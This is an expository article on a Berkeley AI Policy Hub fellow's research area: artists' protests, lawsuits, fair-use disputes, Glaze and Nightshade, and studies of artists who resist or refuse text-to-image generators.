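# Janiya Peters: doctoral research at UC Berkeley on artists and generative AI

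## Janiya Peters and the AI Policy Hub fellowship, 2023–24

Janiya Peters was a doctoral student in the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, and a 2023–24 fellow of the university's AI Policy Hub, which trained graduate students to turn research on artificial intelligence (AI) into policy proposals. The fellowship research appears to have concerned creator communities that resist text-to-image generators, such as Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. These programs make pictures from written descriptions. They are a kind of generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from many existing examples. Creator communities are groups of people who make and share creative work, often on a common platform such as DeviantArt or ArtStation. Their resistance has included protests, lawsuits and refusal to use the tools.

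### What generators learn from, and what artists have at stake

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, which are its training data. Science Friday reported, when DALL-E 2 was current, that companies scraped billions of these pictures from the web, including work by living and dead artists. During training, software adds random noise to a picture in stages until little of the picture remains. The model learns to predict that noise, with the caption as a guide, and so learns to remove it. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the words the user typed. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who works with these tools, points out in Cybernetic Forests' *Swimming in the Tensions* that the process doesn't cut pieces out of old images and paste them into new arrangements.

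Still, the model needs the pictures, though surprisingly few once the basic training is over. Anyone with a finished model can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. *Policy or Community?* (2026) describes a designer who adapts Stable Diffusion with a relatively small set of images to generate architectural visuals. Fine-tuning on one illustrator's portfolio instead produces style mimicry, meaning new images in that artist's recognisable manner. So an artist may reasonably ask who gave permission, whose name goes on the result and who gets paid.

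The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US regulator that polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, took up those questions during Peters's fellowship year. On 4 October 2023 it held a public online roundtable with twelve people from the creative professions. The FTC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Economy Staff Report* (2023) records their remarks. Steven Zapata, an illustrator speaking for the Concept Art Association, said that most artists in the field have to post their work publicly to find clients, which exposes it to scraping. Keeping work offline doesn't fully protect them either. Much commercial art is work for hire, so the client owns the copyright, and a studio could make what Zapata called "a free and tireless replica of you" by training a model on decades of one employee's drawings.

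The problem with credit here is often that artists get too much of it. Karla Ortiz, another concept artist, told the roundtable that people had put her name into prompts thousands of times to get pictures that looked like hers. Zapata added that generated images can end up online under the name of an artist who had no part in making them, and that a client who searches for the name may find the free copies.

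The roundtable provides less evidence about pay, at least for visual artists. The report's examples of lost work come from other trades: a voice actor who lost an audiobook job and a marketing writer who reportedly lost three-quarters of their work when clients switched to AI. These accounts come from invited speakers, whose testimony the FTC's staff summarised. The testimony shows what creative workers feared and how they thought the harm would come about, but the staff did not set out to measure how common it was. Money would not resolve every concern either. In AIhub's *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (2025), researchers write that many artists are happy for others to use and share their art in good faith, but are hurt when they feel someone has taken advantage of them.

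Much of the roundtable's argument was about whether artists should have to opt out of AI training or be asked first. Some developers had begun to let artists opt out of future training through a form, through a third party's list, or by honouring the file that lists what automated crawlers should leave alone on a website. OpenAI had announced such a form two weeks earlier, along with DALL-E 3. The FTC staff reported that the speakers disliked the whole approach. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, said that opting out "is what you get when the fox designs the chicken coop". An artist would have to track every company and every new model. Ortiz asked what happens when the form is not in the artist's language, or when the artist never goes online and doesn't know any of this is happening. And since developers seldom publish their training data, most artists cannot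 tell whether their work was used. The speakers wanted companies to ask artists before training on their work.

I think the complaint about burden is hard to answer, but opt-in is also difficult at scale. The pictures in a set of billions have many owners, and a developer could never trace some of them.

The law offered artists no easy remedy. Science Friday judged that fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, probably covered the generators and made a legal case hard to bring. The FTC's staff wrote that training a tool on protected work without consent, or selling its output, may count as unfair competition under Section 5 of the FTC Act, even where other laws allow it. But a staff report creates no rule, and this one's examples of mimicry included writing style, vocal or instrumental performance, and likeness, but not drawing style.

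### The Hub and its second cohort

The AI Policy Hub was set up to work on unsettled questions like these. CITRIS (the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society), a University of California institute, announced it on 15 March 2022. The CITRIS Policy Lab ran it with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which is part of Peters's own School of Information. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, supported the hub, and its *University of California at Berkeley* (2023) lists a recommended grant of $600,000. Fellows did a year of research and received mentoring from faculty and staff, practical training, introductions to policymakers and the chance to present their work at a public symposium.

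CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*, a retrospective from March 2026, counts three cohorts, 18 fellows and 11 faculty advisers. It opens with the "potentially catastrophic risks" of AI. CITRIS Policy Lab's *AI Policy Hub* also expresses the hope that AI will not worsen division and inequity, and research on artists and image generators fits under that aim rather than under catastrophic risk.

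Peters was the only fellow from the School of Information in the 2023–24 cohort. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows* lists six doctoral students, and the other five, Marwa Abdulhai, Jessica Dai, Ritwik Gupta, Christian Ikeokwu and Guru Vamsi Policharla, came from the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences. The next year's cohort was more mixed, with three fellows from that department and one each from law, public policy and social welfare.

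The fellows' year led up to the 2024 research symposium. CITRIS's *UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium* advertised keynote talks by two Berkeley professors, Ken Goldberg and Niloufar Salehi, and presentations by the fellows on six topics:

- "resistance to text-to-image generators in creator communities"
- cryptography as a means of auditing AI
- deception in AI systems
- "meta-principles" for the safety of generative AI
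- computer vision for humanitarian aid and disaster response
- collective action to hold algorithms accountable

The notice does not match topics to speakers, so Peters's link to the first topic is an inference. Most of the other topics start from the technology and concern how to check it, make it safe or put it to good use. Research on resistance starts from people whose pictures helped to train the generators, but who did not build them and may want nothing to do with them. Few researchers seem to have been working on these people's behalf. As late as January 2025, in *Mitigating Generative AI's Impact on Artists*, the photographer Zhang (2025) called research to protect and support creative workers underexplored.

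Searches of the web, the news and preprint archives found no publication, recorded talk, adviser, collaborator or current position for Peters, though any of these may exist.

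## How artists began to resist image generators

The resistance that Peters appears to have studied began in late 2022, before the fellowship, on websites where artists post their work. Other people organised it, and no source shows that Peters took part.

### Protest on DeviantArt and ArtStation

In November 2022 DeviantArt, where artists had been posting their work for more than twenty years, launched its own image generator, DreamUp. The company presented it as a tool members could use to find ideas, rough out concept art or fill in backgrounds and textures. It said members had already described many such uses.

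Many members were still angry. DreamUp ran on Stable Diffusion, whose training data included pictures scraped from DeviantArt. In *‘I feel betrayed’*, Waite (2022) interviewed a freelance artist going by the name Pete, who said that nobody had asked for consent and that the site would not exist without two decades of artists' uploads. At first, members who objected to AI training also had to opt out by hand. By 12 November, DeviantArt had reversed this and labelled every picture on the site as not authorised for AI datasets.

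Protesters won that concession within days, but it was weak. Anyone collecting the pictures can see from the label that the artist objects, but the label doesn't stop them. Megan Ruiz, an illustrator in Los Angeles, told Waite that an artist's ordinary copyright would count for more in a lawsuit than the label. DeviantArt kept DreamUp, and researchers later measured the tool's effect on uploads.

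Some artists deleted their accounts. When Pete deleted his, he gave up a record of his development that went back to his teenage drawings. That seems a lot to lose, since deletion may keep a picture out of the next dataset but cannot remove it from a model that a company has already trained. An artist who leaves also has less influence on the site, and Ruiz was holding off because she wanted DeviantArt to do better. Neither she nor Pete opposed the technology itself. Ruiz thought developers could build an ethical generator from licensed pictures, and Pete said there were "absolutely uses for AI art".

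ArtStation's users had more at stake, because film and game studios hire from the portfolios there. On 13 December 2022 the site, owned by the games company Epic Games, announced that it would allow AI-generated pictures. The Mary Sue's *‘Enough’*, a partisan account that calls such pictures stolen, describes the protest that followed. Within a day or two artists had set up a chat server to share protest material, and users were posting copies of a "No AI Art" image by Alexander Nanitchkov. Others cancelled paid memberships or closed their accounts. The protesters wanted generated pictures off the site and wanted developers to stop taking their work without permission.

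ArtStation responded much as DeviantArt had, by offering a tag for artists who objected to AI. On 22 December it began applying the tag automatically, but admitted that it did not know how well it could enforce the tag. The next day it began filtering out protest images more aggressively, and artists made the slogan just faint enough to get past the filter.

Posting a slogan is free and everyone who visits the site can see it, but it takes up space in a portfolio that recruiters might be looking at. Artists who held work back gave up more. The Mary Sue reported that some added bigger watermarks, uploaded poorer copies or moved their art behind paywalls, so clients, fans and students could no longer look at it properly. Others left for smaller sites that opposed AI but had not yet earned users' trust or built up much security. The protest continued into March 2023, when *Digital Artists Are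 Pushing Back Against AI* (Babbs, 2023) reported on artists who used the hashtag "No to AI Art" to object to the use of their work without permission or pay.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

By then, three artists had sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in federal court in San Francisco. Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, the concept artist who later spoke at the FTC roundtable, filed the case on 13 January 2023 on behalf of a proposed class, so a win could also cover artists who never joined it. *AI and Artists’ IP* (Williams, 2024) quotes their lawyers' website, which accused the companies of using artists' work "without consent, credit, or compensation".

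In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed every claim in the artists' lawsuit except one, that Stability AI had infringed copyright by copying pictures to train Stable Diffusion. He let the artists amend their complaint. The new version added seven artists, including Grzegorz Rutkowski and Jingna Zhang, and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which they say helped to train Stable Diffusion.

The artists make two main copyright arguments in the new complaint. The first is that copying their pictures to train Stable Diffusion infringed their rights. The training dataset, LAION-5B, contains only the web addresses of about five billion pictures, so anyone who trains on it has to download copies first. The second argument is that the finished model still contains their pictures in compressed form. If so, the model is itself an infringing copy, and a company that distributes it is distributing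 their work. This second argument matters most for DeviantArt, which did not train the model.

The artists and DeviantArt disagree about whether Stable Diffusion contains the pictures it was trained on. The artists quote Stability AI's then chief executive, Emad Mostaque, who said the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. They also cite a study led by Nicholas Carlini, which got Stable Diffusion to produce copies of some training images. DeviantArt replied that the study found only 109 near-copies among 350,000 images, about one in 3,200, and that these 350,000 were the images most often duplicated in the data. Mostaque's claim can't be true of every picture, because two gigabytes divided among five billion pictures is less than half a byte each, far too little to store one. The model may still have memorised some pictures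 that appear many times in the data.

The defendants had other replies. Stability AI (2024) called most of the claims "slapdash and unsupported" and said the artists had not shown that it encouraged anyone to infringe copyright. It also pointed out, and the artists did not dispute, that people can use Stable Diffusion without naming any artist and make pictures that resemble none of the plaintiffs' work. DeviantArt argued that if using the model were enough to make a company liable, the millions of people who had downloaded it would be liable too. Midjourney accused the artists of seeking a monopoly over elements of style.

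The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) was much more favorable to the artists. On 12 August 2024, Orrick let copyright claims proceed against all four companies, including a claim that Stability AI had induced its users to infringe. He also allowed the claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, to proceed.

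Those trademark claims come closest to the complaint about style mimicry. Copyright protects particular pictures, and an artist generally can't own a style. But Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had posted a "style list" with the names of 4,700 artists, including five of the plaintiffs. The artists say this falsely implied that they endorsed the product. They also say that Midjourney let users imitate their trade dress, the overall look by which buyers recognise their work. Orrick agreed that nobody can own "gritty fantasy paintings" and acknowledged that courts have almost always refused to treat an artist's style as a trademark. Still, he wanted evidence because the list, together with software that connects names to looks, made the case unusual.

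Three other claims failed:

- **Removal of copyright information.** The artists said training had stripped out details such as signatures and watermarks. Orrick rejected the claim because they had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their works.
- **Unjust enrichment.** This claim duplicated copyright law, though the artists got one more chance to reframe it.
- **Breach of contract by DeviantArt.** The artists argued that the site's terms let it use their pictures only to run the site. Orrick found nothing in the terms to stop DeviantArt from using a tool that other companies had built, even if they had built it partly from its members' pictures.

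DeviantArt's members felt betrayed when they protested in November 2022, but in its contract ruling the court saw no promise to them that the company had broken.

The artists have not proved anything yet. At this stage a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true and ask only whether they could add up to a violation. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), which summarises an order of 28 September 2026, Orrick will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the artists may represent a class and whether either side should win without a trial. The court had once planned a trial for September 2026, but there is now no trial date. The artists asked for the latest delay, over Stability AI's opposition, and Orrick wrote, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." After an earlier postponement,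 ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) noted that the case was moving slowly compared with newer ones.

A lawsuit can win artists damages or an order that binds the companies, which a protest can't. It should also give their lawyers access to evidence about training that developers seldom publish. But the hearing will come more than four and a half years after the first complaint, and generators have been on sale the whole time. The main training claim against Stability AI is also based on the work of six of the ten artists, because only they had registered copyrights in pictures from LAION-5B before the suit began.

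### The dispute over fair use

Even if the artists prove that the companies copied their pictures, they could still lose, because the copying may be fair use. US courts decide this by looking at the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much of it was taken and the effect on the market for the original. DeviantArt asked Orrick to find fair use straight away, arguing that the training data was very large and the output bore little resemblance to any plaintiff's work. Orrick said the question could not be decided without evidence.

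The developers have a serious argument. Midjourney's *Defendant's Answer to Complaint* (2025), from a separate suit, says that training extracts statistical information from pictures to teach a model concepts, and calls this "quintessentially transformative fair use". On this view, the model uses a picture for a very different purpose from the artist's, and the public gets a tool that can produce many new pictures. Midjourney also said the courts resoundingly agreed, citing two June 2025 rulings in which judges found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books to train language models.

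That reads too much into the two rulings. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025), a law firm's analysis, describes both as narrow and tied to their facts. The judges also disagreed on the issue that probably matters most to artists, whether competition from new, non-infringing AI output counts as market harm. According to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, the judge in the Anthropic case did not accept that it does. The judge in the Meta case thought it could, but found that the plaintiffs had not proved it.

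Illustrators mostly fear competition from generated pictures. A client who uses one instead of commissioning an illustrator has usually not received a copy of the illustrator's work. The artists' case on market harm therefore looks weak if courts count only copies. It looks a good deal stronger if courts also count competition, but the artists will need figures on lost work.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use sided against the developer. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported that on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that the start-up Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright. Ross had built a legal search tool with material derived from Westlaw headnotes, Thomson Reuters' short summaries of legal points. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argued in *Fair Use Analysis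 in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the reasoning also threatens the makers of generators. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

The reach of the Third Circuit's decision is uncertain, though. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, and the decision does not bind courts in California. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) described the whole question as unsettled on 5 November 2026.

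DeviantArt's position has changed a lot since the labels of 2022. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the three companies asked a court to dismiss claims over about 104,000 car photographs, arguing, among other things, that training was fair use.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists who did not want to wait for the courts could try to protect their pictures with software. Computer scientists at the University of Chicago released two free programs for this, Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in 2024. Before posting a picture, an artist can use either program to make small changes that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on the picture.

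Glaze is designed to hinder style mimicry. If an illustrator has treated a portfolio with Glaze, a generator fine-tuned on it picks up a different style from the one people see, so its imitations should come out wrong. Nightshade makes scraped pictures less useful for training by interfering with what a model learns about their subjects. A model trained on enough treated pictures of cows might start to draw something else when a user asks for a cow. Nightshade's makers say they want to make unlicensed training more expensive, so that paying artists for a licence becomes the better option.

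An individual artist has more to gain from Glaze than from Nightshade, because Glaze can help even if only one portfolio is protected. Nightshade depends on many people using it, and it benefits artists in general, including those who don't use it. Both programs take computing time, and their changes to an image can be visible, especially in areas of flat colour.

Neither Glaze nor Nightshade offers lasting safety. Their makers warn on Glaze's website that a future technique may overcome its defense against mimicry and expose art that it used to protect, and they expect that Nightshade will have to keep changing to stay effective. An artist can run a new version on the original file, but not on copies that other people have already downloaded.

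## What studies have found about artists who resist

Since Peters's fellowship, other researchers have published a good deal on artists who resist image generators. Some earlier work looked at artists who liked the tools. In online workshops reported in 2024, 15 artists from ten countries, all of whom already used image generators, discussed what harm the tools might do. One of their main worries was that developers were spoiling the generators by removing glitches and restricting what people could make. The organisers had invited only artists who used the tools, and an artist who had deleted a DeviantArt account in protest would probably have named a different harm.

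### What happened to uploads

Upload records give the best evidence of what artists did, as opposed to what they said. In *Hiding From Generative AI* (2025), University of Toronto researcher Lin measured how often artists posted on DeviantArt before and after the site launched DreamUp in November 2022. Lin estimated that the launch led digital artists who did not use AI to upload 21% less.

A simple before-and-after count could not have shown this, because uploads rise and fall for many reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Lin therefore compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 artists who specialised in handmade things such as jewellery and dolls, and who had much less to fear from a generator. To see how the comparison works, take some invented numbers. Suppose the digital artists' monthly uploads fell from 100 to 84 while the craft artists' rose from 100 to 105. The digital artists lost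 16, but they would have gained 5 if they had followed the craft artists, so the estimated effect is −21. (Lin's own model compares proportions, which for these invented numbers would mean dividing 84 by 105 and reporting a fall of 20%.)

The method assumes that, without DreamUp, the two groups would have kept following similar posting trends, as they had before the launch. But in the August 2024 version of the paper, Lin notes that craft artists posted slightly more afterwards, perhaps to stay visible among the AI pictures. If that is why, DreamUp affected the comparison group too, and part of the 21% is the craft artists' gain rather than the digital artists' loss. The estimate also drops to between 10% and 19% when Lin limits the influence of artists with extreme or erratic upload counts. However, the estimate could also be too low, because Lin collected the data about ten months after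 the launch, when some artists had already deleted their accounts, and the angriest protesters may be missing.

Lin examined whether the artists had stopped making art or only stopped showing it on DeviantArt, using 1,467 artists who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. The digital artists in this group cut their DeviantArt uploads by 24% relative to the craft artists. Their Instagram posts fell by 6%, too little to distinguish from no change. Lin concluded that they kept working but held pictures back from DeviantArt.

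The Instagram comparison also helps separate DreamUp's effect from that of general gloom about AI. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 had all opened to the public in the four months before DreamUp, and gloom about them might have cut uploads everywhere, but then Instagram posts should have fallen too. Lin's estimates are rough, however, and their margins of error are wide enough to include a fall of up to about 18% on Instagram and almost no fall on DeviantArt.

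Lin found no sign that artists were withholding their best pictures, or that better artists withheld more than others. Views and favourites per picture hadn't dropped either, so artists don't seem to have left because they lost their audience to AI pictures. Lin thought anger or fear of future competition more likely, but upload records can't show why artists left. The facts behind the anger are also disputed. Lin writes that members' pictures entered DreamUp's training data by default, while DeviantArt's *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp* denies that the company ever used them that way. Lin's 21% is an average over more than a year, so DeviantArt's quick concession on labels can't have brought all the uploads back.

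Lin cites a similar finding by Huang, Fu and Ghose about LOFTER, another art platform. Artists there posted 40% to 50% less after the site introduced an image generator. Uploads stayed low even after LOFTER removed the generator, which looks more like lost trust than a reaction to the tool itself.

Artists may also post less simply because they are discouraged. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a large site for anime and manga art, after the company behind NovelAI released an image generator in October 2022. They compared about 675,000 illustrators with about 60,000 comic artists, who faced less competition because the generator could not reliably keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to the comic artists'.

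Pixiv had not built NovelAI, so its members had less reason to punish the site. Kim and colleagues found that each illustration was getting fewer bookmarks. Uploads also fell most among artists who drew the characters and franchises most heavily flooded with AI images. Illustrators whose posts mostly linked to shops or paid subscriptions cut their uploads by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for the rest. Artists may have posted less because they were losing their audience, which would explain these findings even if none of them were protesting.

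Kim and colleagues also found a much larger effect among the most prolific 1% of artists, and they argue that studies of successful artists may overstate the decline. Their argument applies to Lin, who sampled people whose work DeviantArt had picked for its daily featured section. A fall of about 10% may be closer to the truth for ordinary members, although the two studies covered different sites and events. It is still unclear how much of either fall was resistance.

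### Consent, credit and compensation

*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) traces the call for consent, credit and compensation to Monica Boța-Moisin. She coined the phrase in 2017, before the lawsuit against Stability AI, to protect the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. Applied to generative AI, it means that a company should get creators' free and informed permission before training on their work, acknowledge their contribution, and compensate them with money or in some other way.

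Kyi and colleagues asked 20 creative workers whether they wanted consent, credit and compensation for the use of their work. Seven were artists or designers, six writers and seven programmers. All of them wanted compensation and almost all wanted companies to ask first, but they were divided about credit. Some thought they were not famous enough for it to matter, and some employees thought the credit belonged to their company. Others did not want their names attached to what strangers might generate. One designer said they would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on their work.

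For some participants, consent also depended on how capable the tools were. Almost all believed generative AI was not yet good enough to replace them, and for that reason some were relaxed about AI being trained on their work. One programmer said it would be much harder to give permission if the tools threatened future jobs. The tools have improved very quickly, so someone who agreed because they were still weak might regret it within a year or two. Kyi and colleagues therefore recommend that companies ask for consent again as the technology and working conditions change.

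Employees have a further difficulty because their employer often owns what they make. Some interviewees accepted this as part of the job, though many wanted extra money if the company kept using their work after they left. They were more protective of personal projects. But an employee who objects may have to choose between agreeing and looking for another job, and Kyi and colleagues warn that the freedom to refuse "may exist only in theory". This is a serious gap in the framework, since a company could get every employee's signature without giving any of them a real choice.

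These views may not represent artists well. Kyi and colleagues found participants through their own contacts and through Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers, so they did not seek out opponents of AI. But every programmer in the group was a company employee, and programmers made several of the remarks about employers owning the work. A freelance illustrator whose income depends on a personal style may feel differently.

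### Refusal at work and outside it

Artists can also resist by refusing to use generative AI. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026. Most had to show a portfolio or other proof that they were working artists. Of those who answered, 85% never used generative AI in their work and 88% never used it to make images. Almost all (99%) disliked it, and 92% disliked it strongly.

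Because these figures are so lopsided, it matters how the respondents were recruited. The first author, who is also an illustrator, handed out flyers at an artists' convention and asked trusted artists to share the survey. Most of the other respondents came through social media posts by artists in her network. Jiang and colleagues paid respondents nothing and presented the survey as research into AI's effects on the workplace. Artists who had lost clients to AI therefore had much more reason to respond than those who occasionally used Photoshop's AI features without much thought. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. The 99% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of all professional artists who dislike generative AI.

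Roughly a third of respondents had bosses or clients who encouraged them to use AI, another third had ones who discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. The encouragement came mostly in formal employment. One respondent's former boss had said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". Many of the respondents who had used generative AI did so because an employer or client pressured them.

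Artists who never use an image generator may still have to work with its output. Some survey respondents had to base their own designs on AI pictures that clients sent them, and 45% came across AI-generated images in their practice every day. A third faced shorter deadlines. Although 38% worked in industries with organised labor, only 12% were union members, so few had a union to help them push back. A respondent's report of never using AI is therefore a poor measure of how much AI has changed their job.

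Freelancers more often had clients who wanted no AI, because of worries about copyright, quality or reputation. Some had built up a clientele that hired them partly because they did not use AI. Still, 54% of all respondents said generative AI had reduced their income, and 80% felt they were competing with it.

Money is less of a factor in Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. They interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024, only one of whom made a living mainly from art. Many gave their work away as gifts or shared it in fan communities. Few had an art director or manager, so they risked less by refusing AI than an employee would. Several described refusal as a way to support other artists, including professionals who might lose work. One had stopped posting art online and showed it only in person.

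The 15 participants' attitudes toward generative AI did not always match their use of it. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. Eight never used it, six rarely did and one sometimes did. One neutral participant never used it, while another who strongly disliked it had once asked a chatbot to explain a technical idea and felt guilty afterwards. A science fiction writer would not let AI write stories but had used it to edit pitch letters. Some of the professionals surveyed by Jiang and colleagues made a similar distinction, using chatbots for marketing keywords or meeting transcripts but keeping AI out of their pictures. Many artists who resist AI evidently refuse some uses of it, but they differ on which ones.

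Taylor and colleagues tried to avoid hearing only from opponents. Their advertisement on Reddit and Twitter asked for "attitudes (positive or negative)", and they paid each participant $25. Most of those who answered were still sceptics, and the researchers then decided to concentrate on why. They note that transgender, non-binary and disabled Americans tend to view AI more negatively than other people, and ten of their participants were trans, non-binary or gender non-conforming.

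The findings are stronger where groups recruited in different ways agree, and they agree most about consent. The queer artists objected to training without permission, much as the creative workers in Kyi and colleagues did. One said that permission would make generative AI a lot more ethical, but still worried that people might use a model to make pictures that were derogatory to others, which is close to the designer's fear about the far right. Another would not have trusted an opt-out, because an artist cannot check whether the developer respects it. Both groups wanted some say over what happens after training, which a one-off permission doesn't provide.

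### Pressure to oppose AI

Artists can also face pressure to oppose AI. Members of the digital art commissioning community examined in *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) expected artists to do so publicly, but they disagreed about what counted as using AI. They argued over AI for brainstorming, pose references, tracing and automated brushes. They were most bothered by the thought of an artist passing off a generated picture as hours of drawing by hand.

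In a community like this, artists who want commissions have a reason to condemn AI whatever they privately think. An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that getting caught with AI art was "a death sentence" in any serious field. Some artists may therefore use generators secretly and deny it, even to researchers, and a survey of self-reported use would count them as refusers.

Lin checked the tags and descriptions on DeviantArt artists' work and found that 11% of the artists had labelled at least one picture as AI-made. Lin then looked for secret users among about 8,000 artists who had disclosed no AI, and found only four with a picture that DeviantArt's system had marked as AI-generated. That system relies on information stored in the image file, so it could miss an artist who removed the information or redrew a generated sketch by hand. On Pixiv, Kim and colleagues found that fewer than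 0.5% of established artists had switched to posting mainly AI work. Most artists on both sites did not openly adopt the tools in 2022 and 2023, which is consistent with what many artists later told interviewers. They may not all have refused on principle, since some may have had no use for a generator or found the results poor.

Lin estimates that artists on DeviantArt who adopted AI increased their uploads by 55% to 60%. Artists who stayed away from AI and also posted less lost visibility, because they were competing for attention with people who were posting far more.

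Artists who refuse to use AI also face extra work because people suspect them of using it. Participants in Taylor and colleagues' study had seen people falsely accuse artists of using AI, often because of an oddly drawn hand. Some artists now record themselves drawing to prove a picture is theirs, and a respondent to the survey of professionals did the same. It seems unfair that artists who never wanted anything to do with generators have to do this, but a community that bans AI art needs some way to identify it.

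### Artists who already worked with machine learning

Sanchez, Dzhimova and colleagues (2026) instead studied media artists who had adopted the technology early. For *Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution*, they interviewed 30 people who had made art before 2020 with or about machine learning, the broader family of techniques behind generative AI. Many had trained small models on data they had collected themselves. The researchers picked candidates from online galleries of such art, so their sample favours users about as strongly as the survey of professionals seems to favour opponents.

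These artists disagreed about the ethics of large models. Four thought such models were bound to be unethical, because nobody could gather so much data without exploiting people. Three thought responsibility lay with whoever used a model, and three others put creative freedom first. One of those last three would happily have trained an AI on all the music in the world. Another artist held back a finished piece for about six months because of doubts about the large model used to make it.

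Only two artists were thinking of giving up machine learning. One had "fallen out of love" with the field, which they felt did more harm than good, and felt creatively blocked. Six planned to keep exploring new AI tools, and another six preferred to stay with the ones they knew. Sanchez and colleagues did not check whether anyone acted on these intentions.

Several participants also found the new generators too predictable and too hard to take apart, objections that had little to do with consent or pay. Some of the queer artists had made a similar complaint, saying they preferred the strange pictures from early models to the polished ones that came later. An artist can therefore reject a commercial image generator and still be interested in what AI can do.

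In five of the 29 interviews with media artists, participants described growing scepticism or rejection within the art world. One, who had worked in editorial illustration, said that nobody had objected to AI tools three or four years earlier, but that people now asked which models the artist used and whether the data was ethically sourced, and some refused to work with the artist at all.
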